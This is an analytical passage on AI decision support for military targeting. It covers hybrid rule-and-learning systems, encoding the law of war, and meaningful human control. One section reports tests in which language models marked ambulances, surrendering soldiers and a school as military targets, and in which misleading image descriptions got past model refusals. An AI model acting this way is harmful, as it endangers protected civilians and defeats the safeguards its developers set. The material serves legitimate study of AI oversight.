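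Ownby and Kott call their evidence statistically significant, but they put the significance of the scores at 81 per cent, well below the usual 95. Tossing a coin would give 11 or more wins out of 18 about a quarter of the time. The result for movement was stronger, with the staff's average error in predicting where enemy teams would go twice as large as RAID's.

The conditions suited a computer because RAID received complete, error-free data on the location, strength and movement of every team. The enemy therefore could not hide, although it could feint. Of nine feints, RAID caught four and the staff caught three. The commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations and could deviate only as needed, so the experiment could not test whether they would have rejected a bad one. The score combined progress, enemy deaths and the avoidance of friendly and civilian losses, and the experimenters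 set the weights for each type of mission.

In one game, RAID labelled an enemy team on the flank "cowardly". The commander kept advancing without reinforcing the flank, and the team never attacked. The experimenters could check such labels because they had told some enemy teams which emotions to play and had them log their actions. Nobody has a known right answer to check against in real street fighting.

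Deep Green, a DARPA programme planned to start in 2008, left more of the work to people. AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead* describes three components. Commander's Associate lets officers describe their own options by drawing and speaking. Blitzkrieg simulates many different futures from those options. Crystal Ball compares the futures with data from the operation, updates the likelihood of each, and alerts the commander when a bad one is becoming more likely. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid* quotes the agency as being interested in reusing RAID technology for some of these functions.

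At the start, the programme aimed to complete a cycle of three options for each side in under 30 minutes, and eventually in three minutes. Its manager, Colonel John Surdu, regarded getting software to interpret a plan from a sketch as a major hurdle. Officers devise the options and choose between them, but the software directs their attention. If the enemy made a move that Blitzkrieg had never simulated, Crystal Ball would have no likelihood estimate to raise and no basis for sending an alert.

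### Faults where learning meets rules

A learned model can misread a picture, and written rules can be wrong. A hybrid system can have either fault, and it can also fail when each part works as its builders intended, because of how the parts are combined.

The simplest failure occurs when a correct rule is applied to a wrong symbol, as with the drilling rig. Handschuh and colleagues concede that a plausible but wrong value can pass every check in their design for reading documents, and they recommend a second reader, a person or a cross-check.

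A subtler failure comes from training. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes "reasoning shortcuts", in which a system reaches the right answers using the wrong concepts. For example, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If engineers train it only on whether it should stop, the network doesn't have to tell the two apart and may learn to label both "red light". The car still stops every time and passes its tests. If a new rule then lets it pass a red light in an emergency when no pedestrian is on the road, the car would mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

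A targeting aid could fail in the same way. A force might train one on past decisions, with a rule to refuse any target beside a school or a clinic. If the network learned to label both buildings "school", its refusals would still be correct, because the rule treats both the same way. But if new orders permitted attacks beside schools that are empty for the holidays, the system would also stop refusing targets beside clinics. Engineers can reduce this risk by labelling the buildings in the training pictures as well as the final decisions. That takes a lot of labour, and Marconato and colleagues regard finding an effective remedy without it as an open problem.

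Information about uncertainty can be lost between the network and the rules. A classifier produces a score, but a simple rule takes only a yes or a no, so a programmer chooses a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, scores of 0.81 and 0.99 both become "launcher", and the rules treat them the same. More is lost when a rule has several conditions. If three conditions are each 90 per cent likely to be true, and independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.9³, or 73 per cent, but the officer sees three green lines, one for each condition.

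Engineers disagree about how to handle a network's uncertainty. *NEUROSYMLAND* carries probabilities through its rules, which preserves that uncertainty but depends on the network's scores being accurate. Handschuh and colleagues record a model's confidence but never accept a statement because of it. They want evidence that a rule can check, such as a quotation that appears in the source. This works for documents, but a blurred shape in a drone video has no equivalent of a quotation, so a targeting system has to rely on either the scores or another sensor.

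Written facts look the same on the screen after they go out of date. In the invented survey, an old no-strike list left about 15 more false flags than a good one, and each had a green line. Software may also treat a missing entry as permission. The rule language that Handschuh and colleagues use returns "unknown" for a missing fact unless the programmer has declared the list complete. No register of clinics in a war zone is complete, so a check built this way would turn amber for an unlisted building, with the date of the list beside it. The language can also withdraw every conclusion that rested on a source once someone revokes that source, so a target nominated based on a retracted report would drop off the target list automatically.

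Rules can also contradict each other. One of the checkpoint rules in Solanki and colleagues' study requires an asset at each gate at all times. Another forbids moving all assets "unless a confirmed threat requires it". If a confirmed threat does require it, the second rule allows the move but the first still prohibits it, and both have the priority "high". A language model will produce a plan anyway, and might produce a different one if the request is rephrased. A conventional program needs an explicit order of precedence. If nobody decides on one, the order in which a programmer wrote the rules may determine which one applies.

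Handschuh and colleagues suggest a "Fail-Safe Union", which takes the strictest of several verdicts and treats a missing verdict as a cautious one. Its drawback is that false alarms from all the sources add up. An unnecessary refusal usually does little harm when an attack is planned hours ahead, but it could lead to the crew's deaths when a missile is approaching their ship. Somebody with authority over the operation therefore has to choose how the verdicts are ranked.

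The record of rules that a hybrid produces can make all of this harder to notice. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that symbols people can understand give them a common language with an AI system and make its decisions easier to interpret. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* also describes rule-based military systems as highly interpretable. Both are right about the inference, and the record does help when the fault lies in a rule. But it covers only the reasoning that follows perception. In Marconato and colleagues' example, the car's record would show that it stopped for a red light when a pedestrian was standing in front of it. DARPA's ANSR programme now funds research on hybrids that engineers can assure, but even a complete record of the reasoning does not guarantee that it started from a true fact.

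For the drilling rig, the record might read: object 12 is a launcher; launchers are a permitted target type; object 12 is not on the no-strike list; nominate object 12. Each step follows from the ones before it, and only the first line is false. The record gives no reason for that line because a neural network computed it from millions of weights. A legal adviser who checks the record will find every rule correctly applied. To find the mistake, the adviser needs the picture, the score before the threshold was applied, and the other labels that came close, such as "drilling equipment, 0.07".

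## Can the law of war be written as rules for a machine?

If the classifier had been right and the vehicle beside the warehouse had been a rocket launcher, the green lines on the officer's screen would have been based on a true fact. The lawfulness of the strike would then have depended on how closely the written rules matched the law. Programmers can copy some of the law of war into code almost word for word. For other parts, they must first answer questions that the law leaves to the commander.

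Whether a norm can be written as a rule for a machine depends less on how strict it is than on whether a database or sensor can establish the relevant facts. The ban on attacking soldiers who have surrendered is absolute, but a program can apply it only if the program can recognise surrender in an image. A local order not to bomb before six in the morning has far less legal weight, but a program can apply it by checking the time.

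### Lists and fixed prohibitions

A no-strike list is the easiest case. A rule to protect hospitals might read:

*If the target is within 500 metres of a listed hospital, reject it.*

The program needs only two sets of coordinates, but its rule differs from the law it represents. A hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to commit acts harmful to their enemy, and normally only after they have ignored a warning. Coding that exception would require facts that no list contains. It is simpler to leave the exception out, which makes the code stricter than the law, and let a senior officer lift the block manually.

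The 500-metre figure does not come from any treaty either. Somebody chose it, and it may be too small for a heavy bomb. A green line from this rule means very little by itself, because a target can be far from every hospital and still be a family's house.

### Orders with conditions

Many rules of engagement have an "if this, then that" form that suits a computer. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, gives two American examples, drawn from research on leaked documents and testimony. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an expected 30 civilian deaths put a strike into a category that needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President. In Afghanistan in 2008, the threshold for sending an urban strike up the chain was reportedly 35. The Iraqi order could become:

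*If expected civilian deaths are 30 or more, send the request to the Secretary of Defense.*

A casualty threshold works well as code because it determines who must decide on an attack, without determining whether the attack is lawful. Its weak point is the estimate of expected deaths. A building might be empty or hold three families, but the rule requires a single number. If the threshold is 30, a strike with an estimate of 29 stays at the lower level of command. Two strikes on the same street with 20 expected deaths each would also stay there, unless someone specified that the threshold applies to the whole operation. Staff who know the threshold can also revise their assumptions until the estimate falls below it.

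Other orders are simple in form but contain a difficult term. The Australian cadets who played a gunner could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. A program can check whether someone has ticked a box for "hostile intent", but it can't look up a stranger's intentions in a list.

### "Excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". As a rule for a machine, that might become:

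*If expected civilian harm is greater than k × expected military advantage, reject the target.*

Civilian harm includes deaths, injuries and ruined homes, which have no common unit, and military advantage has no unit at all. A programmer could give a launcher 10 points and a bridge 25, but the treaty contains no scale for such points and no value for *k*. The points would also go out of date, because a launcher that is about to fire on a town matters more than one that has run out of rockets, and a bridge loses much of its value once the enemy has crossed the river elsewhere.

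Forces can avoid the problem by leaving out military advantage and capping expected civilian deaths. Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026) repeats a New York Times finding that Israeli officers in Gaza could risk up to 20 civilian lives in each airstrike and up to 500 a day, a limit that the army lifted after a few days. A cap is easy to code, but it differs from the treaty's test. Five expected civilian deaths could be excessive if the target is an empty truck, even though the strike would pass a cap of 20.

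The duty to take feasible precautions resists coding for another reason. As Völkerrechtsblog's *lessons learned from the minab school strike* explains, there is no general set of measures that a force must take before every strike. A programmer could write:

*If a drone can reach the target within 15 minutes, take a second picture before approval.*

That is a sensible minimum, but an officer could meet every item on such a checklist and still miss the obvious precaution. On a particular day, that might be to wait until a market closes, use a smaller bomb or telephone an aid organisation, none of which the rule includes. The only available drone might also be protecting a patrol under fire.

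Code can still support an open standard by enforcing a procedure for applying it. A system could block the release of a target until a named legal adviser had recorded why the expected harm was not excessive. The adviser would make the judgement, and the program would only check that it had been made.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to build the law of war into a weapon is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed with US Army funding in the late 2000s. The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which closes the throttle when the engine runs too fast. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out:

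1. The system turns information about the target and its surroundings into statements that a program can reason with.
2. The governor compares these statements with constraints that people have written from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Some constraints forbid an attack and others require one. The weapon may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one constraint requires it to fire, so the default is to hold fire.
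3. If the attack passes, the governor searches the available weapons and ways of using them for a combination that would destroy the target with acceptable harm to civilians. The acceptable amount depends on how important the target is. If no combination qualifies, the weapon does not fire.

One of Arkin's simulated scenarios drew on a 2006 event in which an American drone filmed Taliban fighters gathered at a cemetery and US forces did not attack. In the simulation, the governor also withheld fire, because the cemetery was a protected place.

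Arkin argued that a robot might obey the law more reliably than soldiers, who sometimes kill out of fear or revenge, though he did not claim that it would behave perfectly. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait for better information when a frightened soldier would shoot.

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, objected that the scheme depends on abilities machines did not have. Sensors could detect a human being but could not reliably distinguish a civilian from a fighter without a uniform, and the law does not define a civilian precisely enough to program. He also argued that nobody has a measure of proportionality that a computer could calculate. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, which weakens his point about sensors. His point about proportionality is as strong as before, because the third step works only after someone has decided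 how much civilian harm is acceptable for each kind of target.

Arkin designed the governor for autonomous weapons, but a decision-support system could also use the constraint check to keep targets that fail it off the officer's screen. Many of the objections would then be weaker, since a person would still have to judge every target that passed. The remaining danger is that the officer treats passing the check as proof that the attack is lawful.

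### Harm models and who sets the weights

Arkin's constraints mostly give a yes or a no. Researchers at TNO have proposed a more gradual approach for situations in which every option endangers someone. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, use the term "harm model" for an approximate representation of the values and goals that a system must respect. They match the type of model to the situation:

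- A set of rules may be enough for a fairly predictable system in a limited setting. Their example is Goalkeeper, a gun with which the Dutch navy defends ships at close range.
- Complex situations that stay close to what the designers expected call for better cooperation between people and the system, for example through careful interface design.
- In complex, high-risk situations with very little time, people may have to set the limits beforehand and let the system act. The designers must then express the values as fully as possible in a mathematical model.

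Such a model could also advise a person who still makes the decision. Elands and colleagues illustrate the third case with a United Nations compound in a civil war. Armed drones are approaching while refugees walk towards the gate. The commander has been using a live picture from her own drone to shoot down only drones that are not above the refugees, but then the picture disappears. She can keep firing by hand without knowing where the refugees are, cease fire, or switch the defences to automatic. The automatic system still receives her drone's data and avoids drones above people, but it is less accurate than a skilled operator.

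The paper gives no formula or numbers for this case. A simple harm model would add up the expected casualties, with a weight for each group:

*H* = *w*ᵣ × (refugees) + *w*꜀ × (people in the compound)

It would recommend the option with the lowest *H*. All figures in the table below are invented. The first two columns of numbers show expected casualties, and the other three show values of *H*.

| Option | Refugees | Compound | Equal weights | Refugees count 3 times | Compound counts 6 times |
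|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep firing by hand | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 12.5 | **7** |
| Cease fire | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | **4.5** | 18.5 |
| Switch to automatic | 1.5 | 1 | **2.5** | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The facts are the same in all three columns, and only the weights differ. With equal weights, the model recommends the automatic mode. It recommends ceasing fire if a refugee counts more than twice as much as a person in the compound, and continuing to shoot blind if the force counts its own people more than five times as heavily as the refugees.

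The weights do not matter when one option is worse for both groups. In the scenario, the first refugees will soon reach the compound, where they cannot find immediate shelter. Suppose this raises the expected refugee casualties of ceasing fire from 0.5 to 2. Ceasing fire is then worse than the automatic mode for both groups, so no positive weights could justify it. But a wrong estimate can change the result as easily as a different weight. If the automatic mode would actually hit 3 refugees instead of 1.5, its total with equal weights is 4, and ceasing fire would have been the better choice from the start.

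Elands and colleagues want a team with a mandate to choose the weights, including lawyers, legislators, ethicists, military users, engineers and non-governmental organisations. The team would do this as part of a wider design process that continues throughout the system's life. They regard making the values explicit as the legislator's responsibility, and observe that military operations currently specify only particular constraints, such as rules of engagement. Some formal body, probably the government, would choose the team's members, but they acknowledge that no institution yet exists to judge whether a team is representative. Their examples of members do not include the people who live where the system will operate, although the refugees have the most to lose from a low value of *w*ᵣ.

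The scenario also exposes a practical weakness in the approach. Elands and colleagues say the human operator must take over if the model does not cover the situation. But the commander turned to the automatic mode because she had lost track of the situation, so she would be taking back control with less information than the machine has. The researchers describe the whole method as still heavily under research.

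### Rules for the structure, a language model for the open terms

A harm model replaces an open term such as "excessive" with a number. Another option is to keep the term and have a language model interpret it, while ordinary logic controls everything else. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) tested this on a German criminal law against incitement to hatred. Rulemapping is a commercial method in which lawyers draw a statute as a tree of conditions. Von Cossel is affiliated with the company behind it.

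In simplified form, a social media post is illegal under the provision only if it meets three conditions. It must incite hatred or call for violent or arbitrary measures, attack a protected group or someone for belonging to one, and be likely to disturb the public peace. The language model receives one narrow question at a time, with a short legal explanation, and answers yes or no. A conventional program combines the answers and classifies the post as legal if any required condition is not met, however offensive the post is.

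Von Cossel compared this with a single long prompt that gave the same models the statute, the definitions and the logical structure in words. The test used 868 German posts on which two trained lay readers had agreed. Precision is the share of posts the system marked illegal that the readers had also judged illegal. Recall is the share of posts the readers had judged illegal that the system found.

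| Model | Rulemapping: precision | Rulemapping: recall | Long prompt: precision | Long prompt: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| OSS 120B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

With the long prompt, most models found nearly every illegal post but also marked many legal ones as illegal, apparently because they treated offensive posts as criminal. With the tree, precision rose for every model, and three reached at least 0.8 on both precision and recall. The other three did much worse. GPT-5 mini missed 86 per cent of the illegal posts, because a single mistaken "no" prevents a finding of illegality and the tree has no way to correct it.

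The results probably overstate how well the method works, because the test left out the 132 posts on which the lay readers disagreed, which are likely to be the hard cases. On a separate set of 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, GPT-4o with Rulemapping found eight of the nine illegal posts and raised five false alarms, a precision of 0.62. With the long prompt, it raised 22 false alarms. Nine illegal posts are too few for firm conclusions, but the advantage over the long prompt is large.

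Some of the law of war is structured like the German statute. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A decision tree could have a separate question for each condition and show the officer both answers. Proportionality is harder to divide because it is a single comparison between expected civilian harm and anticipated military advantage. A tree would end in one question, "Is the expected harm excessive?", and the language model would make almost the entire judgement.

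The effect of an error also depends on which question the tree answers. One mistaken "no" prevents a lawful attack if the tree establishes whether an attack is permitted, but removes a person's protection if it establishes whether that person is protected. A force that wanted mistakes to favour civilians would have to choose the question accordingly. The evidence is different too, because a social media post arrives as a complete text, while a targeting system may have to judge "effective contribution" from a blurred picture of a roof. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) points out that a language model works by statistical inference, so some error always remains. The tree can only limit where that error occurs.

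### What language models do without such rules

Drinkall tested how language models choose targets when no separate program enforces the law. He used GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, all much older than today's leading models, in 90 simulated crises. In each, one model played six invented nations in a 14-turn air conflict set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each nation could take three actions per turn from a menu of 30, which included diplomacy as well as strikes on five military, five civilian and five dual-use targets. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both civilians and armed forces, and attacking one can be lawful.

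Drinkall counted strikes on civilian and dual-use targets. He also estimated the deaths expected from a strike on each target, using three past attacks of the same kind. The estimates ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. He then calculated the average expected deaths for the strikes a model chose, and the expected deaths from the worst strike in each simulation.

| Measure | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
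|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | about 67% | about 33% | about 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Across all models, average expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The choice of model mattered more than the region, although only some of the differences were statistically significant.

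For comparison, six nations taking three actions in each of 14 turns can take 252 actions, and a player who chose at random would hit about 42 civilian targets. The models therefore avoided civilian targets most of the time, but not reliably, and even one deliberate attack on a refugee camp is a grave violation of the law if a person approves it. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression, and he had no human players to compare with the models.

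A symbolic component could have prevented every civilian strike in this experiment with a rule that blocked five of the 30 actions, because the menu labelled the targets. The same rule would not have stopped the dual-use strikes, which were at least five times as common. Whether a dual-use site such as a railway station is a lawful target depends on what the trains are carrying and who is on the platform.

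Newer models have done badly at the seemingly easier task of recognising what is protected. In November 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI published tests of models from eight companies. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* (2026) reports that Vals AI researchers generated nearly 200 drone views of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine and asked the models to mark military targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 per cent of responses, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, and in some images it drew boxes around ambulances and medical staff. Several models marked soldiers who were surrendering. The 71 per cent figure measures how often Claude marked targets, not how accurately, since many of the marked objects may have been genuine military targets.

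Another test used real satellite pictures of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. A US strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The pictures showed a wall that had separated the two sites for years. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 22 of 32 trials, while OpenAI's three models never did so on a plain request. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) explains that a trial counted if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline. A large, careless box around the compound could therefore have counted too. The test does not show that any of these models helped select the school for the real strike.

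Anthropic called the results unacceptable. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a company spokesperson said that the examples were "very clearly" against its rules, and that the evaluation measured image recognition rather than competence in a real operation. OpenAI also prohibits such uses. But no separate component reliably enforced these prohibitions. The researchers met no automatic filter that blocked a request, and a misleading description of the images often overcame a model's refusal. A check against a no-strike list that included the school would have rejected that target regardless of how the model identified it.

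Few developers look for such failures before release. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) notes that the standard safety tests for language models leave out international law and military decision support.

### Open to audit, or hidden in a number

Supporters of encoding argue that it brings value choices into the open. Elands and colleagues say that their approach makes moral and legal aspects "explicit, comparable, and auditable", and that it settles goals and values before the mission instead of leaving the whole burden to the people who carry it out. In the compound example, an auditor could rerun the model with other weights to find exactly when the recommendation changes, which nobody can do with a commander's intuition. Rulemapping offers a similar benefit, because lawyers can correct the explanation of one legal term without changing the rest of the tree.

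Opponents reply that the system's design hides the judgement. A commander who sees "total harm 2.5, lowest of three options" may take it for a measurement, although it also reflects somebody's decision to count a refugee and a soldier equally. Von Cossel, who favours encoding, concedes that his method moves bias into the drawing of the tree and the choice of explanations rather than eliminating it. Drinkall cites a related danger that the philosopher Alan Rubel calls "agency laundering", in which people distance themselves from a morally suspect act by blaming the algorithm. A numerical score makes this easier, because the commander can blame the score and the programmer can blame the committee that approved the weights.

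The supporters have the better argument where a rule restricts what a force may do and people outside the programming team can read it. No-strike lists and approval thresholds meet both conditions, and their faults are fairly easy to find. The opponents have the stronger case on proportionality, where a score can hide both a disputed value and an uncertain estimate. Secrecy strengthens their case further, because making the weights explicit doesn't help others check them if only a contractor has seen them.

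How the system presents its result also matters. Instead of a single score, it could show the commander at the compound that automatic fire is the least harmful option unless she counts a refugee more than twice as heavily as a person inside, in which case she should cease fire. That would return the moral choice to her, and she could make it within seconds. She would still have to trust the estimate of 1.5 refugee casualties, which depends on a drone picture she can no longer see.

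## What does meaningful human control require?

The commander at the compound would make the decision herself, but she would base it on an estimate she could not check. People have long disagreed about whether that amounts to control in the case of autonomous weapons, and the dispute now extends to software that only gives advice.

### From a campaign phrase to UN drafts

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, began to call for "meaningful human control" over attacks. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, credit the group with popularizing the phrase. The word "meaningful" matters because a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on has some control over a weapon, and the group wanted states to require more.

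The phrase soon entered the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular arms. States have never agreed on a definition, and some object that the phrase is too ambiguous for a law. Boardman and McNeish, who work at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, collected the competing terms. Their list, which they call incomplete, combines five adjectives, such as "sufficient" and "appropriate", with nine nouns, such as "involvement", "supervision" and "agency".

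Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues point out in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that the UN expert group later adopted the wording "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase appears in the group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). Delegates had debated its meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

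The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript (2026). The text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In another UN transcript, Türkiye states that "control" and "human judgment" set no new legal standard and do not demand constant direct control of a weapon. A state can therefore endorse human control without promising that operators can predict what a system does or find out why it did it. In November, states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation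 despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

These talks concern autonomous weapons, so they do not cover the officer who approves a recommended target. The attempts to define control overlap a good deal, so they are still useful for judging that officer's position. Hepworth and colleagues take four common elements from two earlier reviews: operators need training and clear information, they need a way to intervene and enough time to use it, testing must have shown the system to be predictable and reliable, and a framework of accountability must cover it from design to retirement. Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* arranges similar material under awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability.

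### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase its best-known theory in 2018. They set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing.** Its conduct must lead back to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

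The theory grew out of a debate about free will. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) explains its background with the example of a drunk driver who causes an accident. When the crash happens, the driver may be too drunk to see the danger or steer away from it. We still blame the driver, because they chose to drink knowing they would have to drive later. Control in this sense can rest on an earlier choice, so neither condition requires a person to be operating the weapon when it fires.

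One way to test tracking is to change a fact that ought to matter and see whether the recommendation changes. Suppose the commander wants to spare hospitals, and staff add one 300 metres from the target to the no-strike list. The 500-metre rule then blocks the attack. A purely learned system might not have learned the commander's concern from past decisions, so nobody could be sure it would do the same.

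The same test also shows the limits of the rule, since an unlisted clinic or a mislabelled drilling rig would not change the recommendation. Each rule has a good reason behind it, but the system fails to respond to the fact that decides whether the strike is lawful. Those reasons can also change before the rules do. If the commander learns at noon that an aid convoy is coming, the software keeps applying the morning's instructions until someone edits them.

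The theory does not specify whose reasons are relevant. A program that enforces a fixed cap on expected civilian deaths tracks the order of the commander who set it, but tracks the law of proportionality poorly. An armed force could therefore report excellent tracking if it measured its systems only against its own orders.

Tracing is harder in a hybrid system because more people shape the result. An engineer may know that the classifier confuses drilling equipment with launchers, but may not feel answerable for a strike. The lawyer who wrote the hospital rule knows exactly what it says but very little about the detector the rule relies on. The officer expects to answer for the approval but has never seen the error rates. Together they have the understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires, but no single person has both.

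Written rules make it easier to find the people who contributed to a system, because each rule can be recorded with its author and approval date, unlike the weights of a neural network. Having their names does not ensure that anyone understands the system as a whole. A force could develop that understanding by giving one person the test results, authority over the rule settings and an explicit duty to answer for both.

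The drunk driver example also suggests why blame may pass from the officer to a commander who allows only ten seconds per target. If the commander knows that the classifier misidentifies civilian machinery as launchers, setting that pace is like the driver's decision to drink.

### Six conditions at the officer's screen

Tracking and tracing do not specify what a headquarters must give the officer. Boardman and Butcher, working with a NATO exploratory team, divided control into six dimensions, which Boardman and McNeish set out. They also distinguished two motives for control. "Effective" control makes a system perform well, while "meaningful" control keeps its use legal and ethical. Flemisch and colleagues give the example of a drug dealer who commands his attack dog perfectly, which is effective control but not the kind society wants.

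The officer in the rig example sees a label, a score of 91 per cent and a list of passed rules. Here is how that officer fares on each dimension:

1. **Freedom of choice.** The officer can approve the target, reject it or ask for another look. The third option is real only if a drone is free and superiors do not treat delay as failure. The officer cannot choose a target that the software never put forward.
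2. **Ability to change the system's behaviour.** Rejecting one target leaves the classifier and its threshold as they were. But someone with the right authority could add a rule within minutes, for example to hold all launchers reported near wells, whereas retraining a network usually takes much longer.
3. **Time.** Ten seconds is enough to read the green lines. It is too short to compare the picture with older images or to telephone someone who knows the area.
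4. **Understanding of the situation.** The green lines report on stored lists and estimates. They do not reveal that the village has been short of water and has hired a drilling crew, which is the fact the officer most needs.
5. **Understanding of the system.** The officer can read the rules and, if the screen shows it, the date of the no-strike list. The score is harder to interpret, because 91 per cent does not necessarily mean that 91 out of 100 such objects are launchers. The officer needs to know how often this label has been right in similar terrain.
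6. **Ability to predict.** A listed hospital within 500 metres will always block a target. How the classifier will treat dust, camouflage or an unfamiliar machine is much less certain, and an officer can learn to anticipate it only by seeing examples of its failures in training.

Explicit rules therefore help with the second dimension and with parts of the fifth and sixth. They do not help with time, and only experiments can show how often they draw an officer's attention away from the picture.

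Boardman and Butcher stress that the dimensions are matters of degree, and they set no minimum for any of them. Two inspectors could therefore agree on how an officer rates on all six and still disagree about whether the officer was in control. The weakest dimension seems a better guide to overall control than the sum or average of the six. An expert with perfect information but one second to act has hardly any control, and extra time is of little use to someone who cannot see the image.

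When several dimensions are very weak, the result is what delegates at the UN talks have called "nominal human control". Someone sits at the screen mainly to satisfy a policy and has little or no power over what happens. Boardman and McNeish connect this with the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the person at the screen takes the blame for a decision that other people and the software had in effect already made.

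### Control spread over people and time

Researchers at TNO and in the HFM-330 group of NATO's Human Factors and Medicine Panel argue that looking only at the officer's screen is misleading. The TNO researcher Jurriaan van Diggelen describes meaningful human control as an "emergent property". *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, 2023) attributes it to the interaction of many people and machines over a long period. Inspectors therefore cannot establish whether it exists by examining the software alone. The same program could be under control on an open battlefield and out of control in a city.

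Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, turn this idea into patterns that designers can use. Each pattern depends on a different kind of human knowledge:

| Pattern | Example | What people must know |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time control | One operator flies a small reconnaissance drone | What is happening now |
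| Distributed real-time control | A pilot, a sensor operator, a mission coordinator and an analyst run a Reaper drone | What is happening now, with each person holding part of the picture |
| Prior control | A Harpy munition searches for a specified radar signal for two hours, then attacks | What could happen before the weapon acts |
| Goal-based control | A driver enters a destination and a navigation system picks the route | What could happen, and how the system turns a goal into actions |

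Van Diggelen and colleagues call the ability to foresee morally important situations "anticipatory awareness". In their example, someone at a base sends a drone over a village on a route that avoids sacred buildings. That person has made the moral choice in advance and keeps control as long as conditions in the village are as they expected. They may lose control if the drone encounters a funeral procession that nobody foresaw.

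Whoever wrote the hospital rule similarly anticipated a launcher parked too close to a hospital, but not a drilling rig that looks like a launcher. A hybrid targeting aid therefore needs both foresight from the people who write the rules and a display that gives the officer a clear view of the current situation. The officer can make up for what the rule writers failed to foresee only if something on the screen reveals it.

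HFM-330's own report, NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), sorts control along three dimensions:

- When do people exercise it, in real time or beforehand?
- Does one person exercise it, or do several share it?
- Is it direct or indirect?

NATO released the report on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). It offers 17 approaches to securing control, covering technical design, situational awareness and organisational training, and says that control needs attention throughout a system's life. Boardman and McNeish, who build on the group's four years of work, describe some of the measures involved. Buyers can write human control into their requirements, and engineers can choose training data that suit the setting. Testers should re-examine a system after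 it is connected to another. Staff need a way to report mistakes and loss of control.

The report links these measures through a "bow-tie" model, which Flemisch and colleagues developed in their 2024 chapter. Safety engineers in the chemical industry use bow-tie diagrams to analyse accidents. They put the dangerous event at the knot, what led to it on the left and what can limit the damage on the right. Flemisch and colleagues build their version in steps:

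1. They begin with a feedback loop in which someone perceives a situation, acts on it and sees the effect.
2. They divide the loop into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They also allow for the fact that people may learn only afterwards whether acting, or holding back, was right.
3. They add other people and then machines, each with a loop of its own.
4. They place the critical moment at the knot, with earlier choices on the left and later consequences on the right.
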